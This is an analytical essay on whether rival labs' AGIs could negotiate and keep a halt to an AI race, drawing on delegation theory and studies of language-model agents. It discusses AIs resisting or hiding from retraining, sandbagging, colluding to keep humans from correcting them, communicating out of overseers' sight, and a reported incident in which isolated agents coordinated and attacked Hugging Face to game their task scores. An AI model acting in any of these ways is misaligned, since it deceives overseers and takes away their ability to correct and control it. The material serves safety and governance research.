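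An earlier decision could also prevent AGIs from using these methods. One method is to make an AGI care about something harmless, called a surrogate goal, enough that rivals would threaten that instead of what its principal values. An AGI might be able to adopt such a goal deliberately, which people can't easily do. But a lab worried about alignment would have good reason to forbid its AGI from changing its own goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also found that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background information.

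### Where AGIs would bargain better

AGIs' clearest advantage over human negotiators would be sharing evidence, because a lab can erase a copy that has seen a rival's secrets. AGIs could also compare far more combinations of chips, payments, research limits and dates for resuming development, and so find deals that people would miss. People could get much of the benefit of these wider comparisons by using AI as a tool.

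A stronger ability to make binding commitments is more dangerous. It helps once the two sides have a deal, because it can prevent the kind of cheating that ruins the die roll. Before that, it lets each side lock in demands that it would have dropped after learning more. A human negotiator who has promised never to give way can usually find an excuse to break the promise. This makes the promise less credible, but it also makes a clash less likely to end in disaster.

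Labs could try to get the benefit without the danger by forbidding their AGIs to bind themselves to any demand until both sides had exchanged evidence, and then letting them bind themselves only to the finished deal. This would work only if both labs followed the rule, since a lab that openly broke it could force the other to choose between yielding and racing. The exchange also might not reveal how much a president would give up to avoid a race, because an AGI could disclose that only if the president had told it the truth.

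## Loyalty to rival principals

An AGI that wants exactly what its lab wants has the same payoffs as its lab, so in the original prisoner's dilemma, a perfectly loyal AGI choosing for lab A would race, just as A would. For this reason, some alignment researchers expect AIs that serve their principals reasonably well to have much the same trouble coordinating as humans do.

The objection is right about an AGI that behaves like a faster copy of its principal. But AGIs can be loyal in different ways, and some may not be loyal at all. People have also long given representatives instructions that differ from their own wishes, because a representative who can't cheat or back down changes what the other side does.

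### When a delegate changes the game

Economists call this strategic delegation. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. A player who gives an agent irreversible instructions to make a certain move has committed to that move. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when everyone knows what the players have agreed with their delegates, any Pareto optimal outcome of the game can become the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats.

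Each lab in the race could give its AGI an instruction like CliqueBot's, to halt only if the other lab's AGI has the same instruction. As long as both labs could see the instructions, neither would gain by changing its own.

Secrecy removes this benefit. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that in standard cases a contract the other side can't see doesn't commit a player, because the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* that secret delegation therefore can't change the result of a game with only one such outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only one is that both sides race. So if B can't see A's instructions, both sides race however well their AGIs negotiate. Showing B the instructions doesn't help if A can secretly replace them later.

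*On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* reaches a similar conclusion about companies that sell through distributors. Delegation has no strategic effect unless the companies can guarantee they have no hidden side agreements, and such guarantees are "virtually impossible to maintain credibly". A lab could likewise publish one set of instructions and train its AGI to obey another.

However, Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that delegation is sometimes worthwhile even when the other side can't see it. This depends on whether the delegate gets instructions or incentives, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to find out what the delegate will do. As with the monitor described earlier, A wouldn't gain by secretly changing its AGI's instructions if B had more than a one in three chance of finding out in time.

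This assumes that B acts on what it discovers. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) showed that even slight noise in observing a commitment can eliminate the advantage of making it. If B is certain that A has kept its instructions, it will dismiss any sign of a change as an error, and A can then change them safely. Suppose instead that B initially sees a 2% chance that A has cheated, and that its tests catch 90% of secret changes and raise a false alarm 1% of the time. An alarm then raises B's estimate to about 65%, so a little distrust can help keep a halt in place. B could also commit to answering every alarm, though it would then sometimes end the halt by mistake.

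Delegates can affect the terms of a deal too. In an example from Koçkesen and Ok, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Acting alone, the second player would accept $1. But if the second player hires an agent who earns a fee only by refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, the first player does better to offer $5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that this can work even if the first player knows about the agent but can't see the contract, because nobody would pay an agent just to accept $1.

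People don't always reason this way. In a similar game tested by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in *Strategic Delegation*, responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate whose instructions the other side couldn't see, because the other side expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. A follower that sent its AGI to negotiate under secret instructions might therefore get worse terms than if it had negotiated for itself.

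### Four kinds of AGI

Whether an AGI could help bring about a halt therefore depends on what it would do, what the rival can see, and what its principal can change. The answers differ for an AGI that follows orders, one that serves its principal's real interests, one with impartial limits on what it will do, and one with goals of its own.

| Kind of AGI | Would it seek a halt? | Could the rival believe it? | Could its principal override it? |
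|---|---|---|---|
| Follows orders | If its principal tells it to | Only as far as the rival believes the principal | Yes, with a new order |
| Serves its principal's real interests | If it thinks a halt is better for its principal | Only if the rival knows that the principal will take its advice | Yes, by ignoring the advice |
| Has impartial limits | It would refuse to build a more dangerous system, but might not negotiate | More easily, if both sides' AGIs have the same limits | Yes, by retraining or replacing it |
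| Has goals of its own | If a successor would threaten those goals | Only if the rival can tell what the goals are | Perhaps not |

### Following orders

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, thinks the first AGIs will probably follow orders, because the people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. It may also be easier to make an AGI follow instructions than to give it good values, and if it follows instructions, its makers could correct mistakes as they went along.

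Herd's argument assumes that this kind of alignment works, but he still expects the number of groups with self-improving AGIs to grow, because whoever has the first one probably won't dare to stop the others. Sooner or later, someone could tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd compares the situation to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

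Critics see a contradiction in this, because if the first attack wins, the first group to have an AGI should also be able to prevent others from building one. But an attack might succeed and still be so bloody that leaders would put it off. Another critic doubts that attackers have such a large advantage in most fields, though biotechnology may be an exception.

Herd thinks the world could survive for a time if only a handful of governments had such systems, as it has with nine nuclear powers. He hopes that leaders who talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a global moratorium and use their AGIs to enforce it. In that case, the leaders would decide on the halt, and the AGIs would only enforce it.

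An order-following AGI therefore gives a rival very little to rely on. Suppose B examines A's AGI and confirms that it always does what A says. B then knows that the AGI will keep the halt for as long as A wants it to, but B still has to judge how long that will be, as it did before the examination.

### Honest advice

An AGI that served its principal's real interests might say that the principal had misjudged the game. If two labs believed the risk of catastrophe was one in twenty when it was really one in four, two honest advisers could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by persuading them of the higher figure. But if the risk really is one in twenty, an honest adviser should tell its lab to race.

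Some people argue that an AI that could foresee an order leading to disaster would prevent the worst outcomes by warning leaders and suggesting a cooperative alternative. This is more plausible for a superintelligence than for an AGI as capable as a top human expert, because leaders already hear such warnings from human experts.

The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading labs understand the risks and continue anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals. To persuade a leader who already knows the race is dangerous, an AGI adviser would have to show that his rival was ready to stop, or that his own victory would be worse than a halt. It would also have to decide whose interests count, since a lab's chief executive, shareholders and staff may want different things.

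B would have trouble learning what A's adviser had said, and more trouble knowing whether A would follow the advice. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an experiment in which a player dividing money could let a third party decide, or could decide alone and claim that the third party had. Players made significant use of the false claim. A government could likewise make a decision itself and then announce that a neutral AGI had made it. To avoid this, the two sides could put the same questions to both AGIs with both principals present.

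### Impartial limits

An AGI with impartial limits would refuse certain work no matter who asked for it. For example, it might never help build a system that nobody knows how to align. If every AGI had this limit, no treaty would be needed to keep AGIs out of that work. Human researchers could continue it without them, but more slowly.

If two labs' AGIs had the same published limit, the labs could also check that limit more easily than each other's full intentions, because each lab could run the same tests on both systems. Neither AGI would have to care about the other lab's success.

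But a limit on only one side could leave that side worse off. If A's AGI refuses to continue and B's doesn't, A gets −1 and B gets 3 in the original game. A would then want to remove the limit, and might remove it in advance if it expected B to remove its own. The limit could instead apply only if the rival's AGI has it too, much like DupocBot's rule, but A would still have to keep that rule in place.

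Katz also found that an unseen contract can sometimes commit an agent, because terms that a principal adds for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, may have that side effect. Something similar might happen with AGIs. Suppose a lab that fears misuse and lawsuits trains its AGI to refuse dangerous work. If removing that training would also make the AGI unsafe to sell, a rival has some reason to expect the lab to keep the training. But the commitment would fail if the lab kept a separate version without that training for its own research.

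### Goals of its own

An AGI with goals of its own might want a halt, even if its principal preferred to race, because a successor could threaten those goals. Its support for a halt would then be more durable than that of an AGI that only follows orders. B might also find this support more convincing, since the AGI would have something to lose if A won.

But an AGI can have its own goals and still take sides. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a tabletop game in which the American AI refused to do more capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge of the labs, but was still willing to sabotage China's progress. A Chinese negotiator who heard only about the refusal would have badly misjudged whose side the AI was on.

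B might not be glad to learn that A's AGI was beyond A's control, since such an AGI could either keep or break the halt against A's wishes. If A could still override the AGI, B would again depend on A to keep the halt.

### Retraining an AGI that objects

Most AGIs that opposed the race would work for labs able to change them. Manheim acknowledged in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that AI companies can punish a refusal or keep trying until they get a system that complies.

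A commenter there imagines an AGI that does alignment research for a lab and concludes that the lab must slow down. The lab might not listen, because the best arguments could be hard for people to follow and everyone involved would have strong motives to continue. Leaders could also press staff to train the AGI to stop objecting, which would give it a reason to resist its training or ignore real dangers.

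An AGI might also keep quiet from the start. Another commenter points out that an AGI that wanted to survive would expect protesting or refusing to backfire, because the lab would train the next version not to do either. A lab therefore can't assume that its AGI has no objections just because it hasn't raised any.

A lab could even keep an AGI that objected and still get useful work out of it. Some research aims to develop methods to prevent AIs from sandbagging, or deliberately doing their tasks badly. An irresponsible developer could use these methods on an AGI that opposed capabilities research. The commenter who raised this wondered whether it was a reason not to develop the methods, but thought an AGI was too unlikely to refuse such research for it to matter much.

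If an AGI refuses to build a successor, its lab may find it easier to choose a different AGI than to change that one. Suppose the case for a halt is so strong that 90% of the AGIs a lab could train would refuse. If the lab trains ten versions and their responses are independent, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one that agrees to build the successor. With 20 versions, the chance is 88%. Versions from the same lab would probably resemble each other, which would lower these figures, but the lab could also vary its training until one agreed.

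The version that agreed might have the poorest judgement, or it might be hiding its real view. In either case, it would be a bad choice for building a more powerful system. The lab would also have ignored a warning from nine out of ten of its own systems.

This pressure affects what rivals can learn from each other's AGIs. If A's AGI says that racing is safe, B can't tell whether A trained it to say so. If A's AGI keeps warning against the race and A still uses it, the warning is more credible, but only if B can see how A trained it.

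### Correction or commitment

Keeping an AGI open to correction makes it harder for the AGI to bind itself. Dai, for example, doubted that a corrigible AI could merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way, and worried that corrigible AIs would be less competitive as a result.

The same conflict arises without a merger. If A can retrain its AGI at will, the AGI's promise to keep a halt isn't binding. The promise becomes binding if the AGI can prevent A from retraining it, but then A can't fix the AGI if something is wrong with it.

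A halt would be a bad time to lose that ability. The rivals would be stopping because they couldn't align stronger systems, and they might not have fully aligned the ones they had. In one tabletop exercise, a well-meaning AGI kept announcing that it was sandbagging, and the other players on its side took this as proof that it was misaligned. A principal that saw the same behaviour in a real AGI would still have good reason to want control over it.

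Whether an AGI that nobody can retrain is worth the risk depends on the alternative. Suppose it would secure a halt worth 2 to each side, but has a probability *m* of a hidden flaw that leads to a catastrophe worth −5. On average it is worth 2 − 7*m*. With a correctable AGI, people can fix the flaw, but the rival trusts the arrangement only with probability *t*. Otherwise both sides race, which is worth −1.25 if the risk of catastrophe is one in four. The correctable AGI is therefore worth 3.25*t* − 1.25 on average.

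Giving up correction is then better only if *m* is less than about 0.46(1 − *t*). If there is a 50% chance that the rival trusts the arrangement, the chance of a flaw must be below about 23%. If other verification raises *t* to 80%, the chance of a flaw must be below about 9%. Better verification therefore weakens the case for giving up the ability to correct an AGI.

The conflict is also narrower than it appears, because shutting down an AGI and retraining it affect a halt differently. If A switches off an AGI that has promised not to build a successor, that AGI won't build one, and B loses nothing unless A has another system that will. A threatens the halt if it secretly changes the AGI or replaces it with one that will resume development.

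The rivals could therefore agree that either principal may shut down an AGI with a role in the halt, but that neither may change it without the other's consent. The fingerprint check described earlier would show whether anyone had altered the weights. This agreement fits Dai's remark about AIs that are corrigible in the same way, since both AGIs would accept correction from the two principals acting together. It doesn't stop A from training another AGI on chips that B can't see. A deadlock could also delay an urgent repair, though either side could still switch the AGI off.

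### Deals at someone else's expense

Even if AGIs could make binding agreements with one another, those agreements might not serve humans. Kokotajlo compares this danger to colonialism. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa and other regions between them more or less peacefully. He imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who expects the laws that keep the peace among Europeans to protect the tribe as well, a prediction that would have been disastrously wrong.

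Kokotajlo expects something similar if there are several AGIs. They might have different designs, goals and owners, and their owners might have told them to compete. The AGIs could compete fiercely and still agree to leave humans out of the settlement.

Sceptics object that Europeans didn't begin as the servants of the people they conquered, whereas each AGI would start out working for some group of humans. Kokotajlo answers with an imaginary island, Atlantis, whose people hire European workers and managers but forbid themselves to learn any European ideas. After three centuries, the Europeans outnumber them 100 to one and run almost the whole economy. He thinks the islanders would be in danger long before then, even though they set the terms on which the Europeans first came. He agrees that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but only if they use it to align the AIs or limit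 what they can do.

The comparison is better evidence for the danger of collusion than for the prospect of a halt. Kokotajlo himself notes that groups able to unite against outsiders still failed to make peace among themselves. The European powers divided Africa, then fought the First World War a few decades later. AGIs might likewise find it easier to agree to take power from humans than to agree to stop racing each other.

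Rival AGIs could also agree both to build no successors and to prevent people from retraining or replacing them. Humans would get a halt but have no say in how it was run or when it ended. The results on strategic delegation do not rule this out, because they cover only the players' interests. The secret half of the agreement that Consensus-1 enforces is a fictional example.

Kokotajlo suggests that labs might prevent such coalitions by training AIs to be bad at coordinating, or by rewarding them strongly for betraying one another. But AGIs trained this way would be little help in arranging a halt. A lab that wanted its AGI to cooperate with a rival's AGI, but not against humans, would have to teach a much finer distinction and check that the AGI had learned it. It would be safer to let the AGIs exchange proposals only where both principals could read them, though the AGIs might find hidden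 ways to communicate.

### Principals that bind themselves

The principals could avoid much of this by making the commitment themselves. They would sign the agreement, accept inspection and face the consequences of breaking it. Their AGIs would advise them, inspect the other side and stay open to correction. B would still need to know whether A had stopped development, but wouldn't have to rely on A's AGI to make A comply.

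Plan A, with its mutual inspection of data centres, works roughly this way. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment would be ready in one to two years. That is quick for a treaty, but it could be too slow if AGIs already existed and the race was continuing.

How much the principals should reveal depends on what they are trying to stop. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so outside groups could check their work. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares that approach with three others, including a ban on AI research that uses large amounts of computing power. The ban is closest to a halt and requires much less disclosure. Inspectors could enforce it with chip declarations and site visits, without access to a lab's algorithms, because there would be no large training runs.

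But a halt that disclosed so little would leave B unsure about A's existing AGIs. A might have given a secret loyalty to one that served as an adviser or inspector. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that full openness about training would make this much harder. Its author, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects a more limited system of outside auditing. Full openness would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead.

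A halt could combine the two approaches. Labs could keep most of their research private while opening the full training records of the few AGIs in the agreement. Auditors could search those records for secret loyalties and for signs that a lab had trained an AGI to stop objecting. They could also compare the version in use with any the lab had rejected.

But letting the principals make the commitment brings back the human obstacles to a halt. A new president could withdraw from the treaty, or a government that thought the danger was a hoax could refuse to sign it. Correctable AGIs couldn't prevent either, though they could warn their own principals of the likely consequences and help the other side detect a violation sooner. A government could make a commitment between labs in its own country firmer by turning it into law, which would also remove the antitrust problem. An agreement between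 states would last only as long as each expected to lose more by leaving than by staying.

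## How current AI agents behave towards each other

Rival labs don't have AGIs that could try to negotiate a halt, but today's AI agents play games against each other, lead simulated states and work in groups. How they behave depends on whether they run the same model, whether they share a goal, and what they can find out about each other. In the evidence so far, agents with a common goal have cooperated on a large scale, while copies of one model with opposing goals have sometimes fought.

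### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

Many leading models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In several experiments these models cooperated less than others, although reasoning might help them to see the benefits of cooperation. For *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado ran a single-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times with each of eight models or settings.

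| Developer | Cooperated without extended reasoning | Cooperated with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 (GPT-4o) | 16 (o1) |
| Google | 96 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 3 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 3 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 100 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 96 (the same model, thinking for longer) |

Reasoning isn't the only influence on cooperation, since Claude barely changed with it and DeepSeek's model rarely cooperated even without it. But Li and Shirado found that reasoning also made a difference within a single model, GPT-4o. They gave it a public goods game, in which players choose whether to pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps.

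A player that cares only about its own payoff should defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so the reasoning models may have understood the game better. A lab might prefer such a model. Suppose GPT-4o and o1 chose to halt as often as they cooperated in these trials. Under the original payoffs, a lab gains 3 when its rival halts and loses 1 when it halts.

| A's model | B's model | A's average payoff |
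|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1.90 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 2.69 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | −0.47 |
| o1 | o1 | 0.32 |

Lab A gets 0.79 more by using o1, whichever model lab B uses. The labs would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when choosing their AIs, and could end up with two models that rarely halt. Cooperative models would help only if each lab could check which model the other was using.

Repeating a public goods game for ten rounds didn't ensure cooperation when Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95% of the time, but the group's overall cooperation rate settled below 50%. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners by keeping their own points while still taking a share of the pot.

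People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would do the same. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds, and each agent had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. In every round they could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. A punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three.

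The four models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People contributed 18.3 in the earlier experiment this one was based on. But OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, though it earned less.

| o3-mini's reasoning setting | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
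|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

Each agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if everyone had contributed fully and nobody had punished anyone, and 40 if nobody had contributed. At the highest setting, the agents therefore did worse than if they hadn't cooperated, probably because punishments used up more tokens than the extra contributions produced. A halt could have a similar problem, since the usual punishment for breaking it is to restart a race that harms both sides.

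These models are old by late-2026 standards, and their successors may behave differently. The experiments also leave out the case that matters most for a halt, the assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. A model that reasoned well might therefore defect in these experiments and still agree to halt a race it thought was dangerous enough.

### Playing a copy or a rival's model

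Rival AGIs would come from different developers and probably have different instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) varied both in a two-player public goods game. They paired GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3. They told each model to put the common good first or to put its own payoff first, or gave it no instructions about its aims.

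In each of 20 rounds, a model could contribute up to ten points. For each point it gave up, each player received 0.8 points. In half the games, Long and Teplica told the models that they were playing "another AI agent". In the other half, they falsely told each model that it was playing itself.

This false information made the models cooperate more or less depending on their instructions. When both were told to be selfish, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round if they thought they were playing themselves. When both were told to put the common good first, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less. Long and Teplica suspect that beliefs about the other player's abilities explain the change, but the models seldom mentioned playing themselves in their written reasoning.

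The effect was also sensitive to the prompts. Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, without asking for written reasoning or reminding the models each round whom they were playing. The average differences for the same pairings fell below 0.7 points and no longer followed a consistent pattern.

In the next games, four real copies of the same model played each other, all with the same instructions. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to put the common good first contributed up to about 2.5 points more when told they were playing themselves. Copies of Qwen3 instructed to be selfish did much the same, but Llama 4 copies with selfish instructions contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

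So labs can't rely on similarity alone to make their AGIs cooperate. The results fit the earlier finding that current models can respond to similarity scores without judging well whether those scores mean anything. The players in these games couldn't inspect each other or make a binding agreement.

### Models that write and read programs

Researchers have also begun to test program games with language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked 12 models to read 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

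The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative program names, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the remaining names in the code with meaningless text, so it was mostly following the programs' logic rather than their labels. Programs that made some choices at random were harder for the models to predict.

An accuracy of 88% could be enough for a halt. If half of all rivals would halt, and a reader is right about 88% of those that would and 88% of those that wouldn't, then a rival predicted to halt has an 88% chance of doing so. In the earlier example with a one in four risk of catastrophe, a side needed to be only 43% confident that its rival would halt before halting too.

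But nobody wrote the test programs to fool this reader, and the test covered only ten rounds. A program that cooperated for ten rounds and defected in the eleventh would count as cooperative, and a lab planning a breakout would want an AGI that behaved this way.

In the second part of the study, AI agents wrote the programs. Every agent ran Kimi-K2, a Chinese model with public weights. Some had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. Over ten stages, the agents could study the results and rewrite their programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran this process ten times for each pairing.

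The deceptive agents tried more often to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' programs, but they didn't score much higher than those opponents. Agents of all three kinds generally did best against the honest ones. The honest agents were instructed to cooperate, but they often wrote programs designed to protect themselves, so they lost only a moderate number of points to the others.

The agents' programs relied most on reading the other side's code at the first stage, then responded more to how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which don't require access to code. These strategies work when players meet many times and can recover from a betrayal, but a successful breakout might end the race before the other side could respond.

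Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which agents with above-average payoffs became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In a more complex game, in which players collected coins and could make each other lose points, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both types. This is less encouraging than the experiments with toy programs, in which populations with enough transparency ended in full cooperation.

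*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed a similar idea, using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. Both studies make program games more practical, because a language model can often judge a program without proving anything about it. But the models read only short programs written for a game, not neural networks.

### Simulated nuclear crises

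States would bring threats, reputations and fear of defeat to talks about a halt. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how models handle these in a simulated nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of rival states. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

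Each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choices. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices.

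The rules explain some of this behavior, which sounds bad for a halt. The side that escalated further gained territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A concession therefore gave up territory without producing any shared benefit, whereas a joint halt could leave both sides better off. Payne may also have encouraged aggression by describing one leader as having a high tolerance for risk and a reputation for unpredictability.

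The evidence about promises is more relevant. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose an action low on the game's severity scale, it did what it had declared 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, 70% of its actions went further than it had declared, and near the top, 60% did. Random accidents could also make an action more severe, but they followed only 5–15% of nuclear-level actions, so they can't account for most of the mismatch. A lab that tested a rival's AGI on small promises could badly misjudge how it would behave when much more was at stake.

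The models also behaved differently under time pressure. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models, largely because it held back, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it built a reputation for restraint, then chose a large nuclear campaign near the end. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

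Still, the side about to lose a race to superintelligence could see it as a game with a deadline. An AGI that had kept a halt for a year might act differently if it concluded that its rival was a month from winning. Labs would need to test their AGIs under that kind of pressure as well as in calm negotiations.

Threats didn't work well either. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. A halt that relied on threats could have similar trouble, though a threat to restart development leaves more time to reconsider than a threat of nuclear war.

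Using the same model on both sides did not guarantee restraint when the copies had opposing roles. Claude Sonnet 4's copies made their first nuclear move on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Gemini's copies made their first nuclear move on turn 1. GPT-5.2's copies played all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force. Each model played itself only once, so these results can't establish how it usually treats a copy.

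Payne also reports some results inconsistently. He writes that 86% of games ended in a knockout, but the totals in his table give 19 out of 21, or 90%. Gemini's game against itself lasted nine turns according to one table, yet he quotes from turn 16 in a footnote. In the main text, he writes that accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's nuclear attacks or threats into all-out war, but in several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. This last conflict matters for judging whether the model would deliberately start an all-out war.

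No human group played the same game, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models were older, but the comparison gives no reason to assume AIs would be calmer than people.

### Cooperation among one developer's agents

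The largest known case of cooperation between AI agents happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

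The agents had a common objective of getting passing scores on tasks that many of them couldn't solve honestly. Although nobody had told them to work together, they shared what they learned and worked on joint projects. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group.

This situation was very different from a race between labs. All the agents came from OpenAI, and one model produced most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of it. One agent could also succeed without another failing.

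The incident therefore shows that agents from one developer can organise themselves on a large scale when they want the same thing, although at least one of the OpenAI agents decided not to join the attack. It doesn't show that an OpenAI agent would make a similar sacrifice to help one from Google, or that either would give up its own developer's win. But it makes collusion a more realistic concern. If two labs' AGIs both wanted something their principals opposed, they might find it easier to work together than their principals expected.

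### People playing the part of AIs

Tabletop exercises simulate a situation closer to the race, but people play the AIs. Participants have reported the two cases mentioned earlier. In one, misaligned AIs refused to build successors they couldn't control. In the other, an American AI withheld capabilities research but was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

These are anecdotes about how people imagine AIs would behave. The players may already have known the argument that an AI should fear its successor, and none of them had been through an AI's training or faced being replaced. One participant said his group's exercise was unrealistic because it started with optimistic assumptions about the AI's values. The AI in that exercise was mostly aligned with its developer's stated aims but didn't trust the people running the lab.

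The exercises are still useful for finding possibilities that a formal model might miss. Researchers could give current models the same roles and see how often they make the same choices.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines the conditions that rival AGIs would face.

| Evidence | Different developers | Opposing aims or instructions | Access to each other's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
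| Li and Shirado | No, in the repeated games | No | No |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Long and Teplica | Yes, in the two-player games | In some games | No |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | No | In some games | Yes |
| Payne | In 18 of 21 games | Yes | No |
| The Hugging Face incident | No | No | No, but they exchanged messages |

The missing experiment would have models from two developers run rival AI projects, each instructed to serve its own side. They could inspect each other, negotiate a halt and make binding promises. After they agreed, each would get what looked like a real chance to resume development in secret. Researchers could vary the risk of catastrophe, so that some games were prisoner's dilemmas and others assurance games.

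Teams of people would need to play the same games, with AI available as a tool. Without that comparison, a high rate of successful halts might only mean that the game was easy. The experiment would also need to be much larger than Payne's. If people kept a halt in 50% of games and AIs did so in 70%, researchers would need roughly 90 games with people and 90 with AIs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

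AI models might recognise a game as a test and keep a promise that they would break in reality. Rival labs could reduce that doubt by trying a small agreement with real consequences. For instance, they might stop one kind of training for two weeks and let each lab's AI inspect the other's records. People could inspect the same records separately to check whether the AIs had missed a violation or raised a false alarm.
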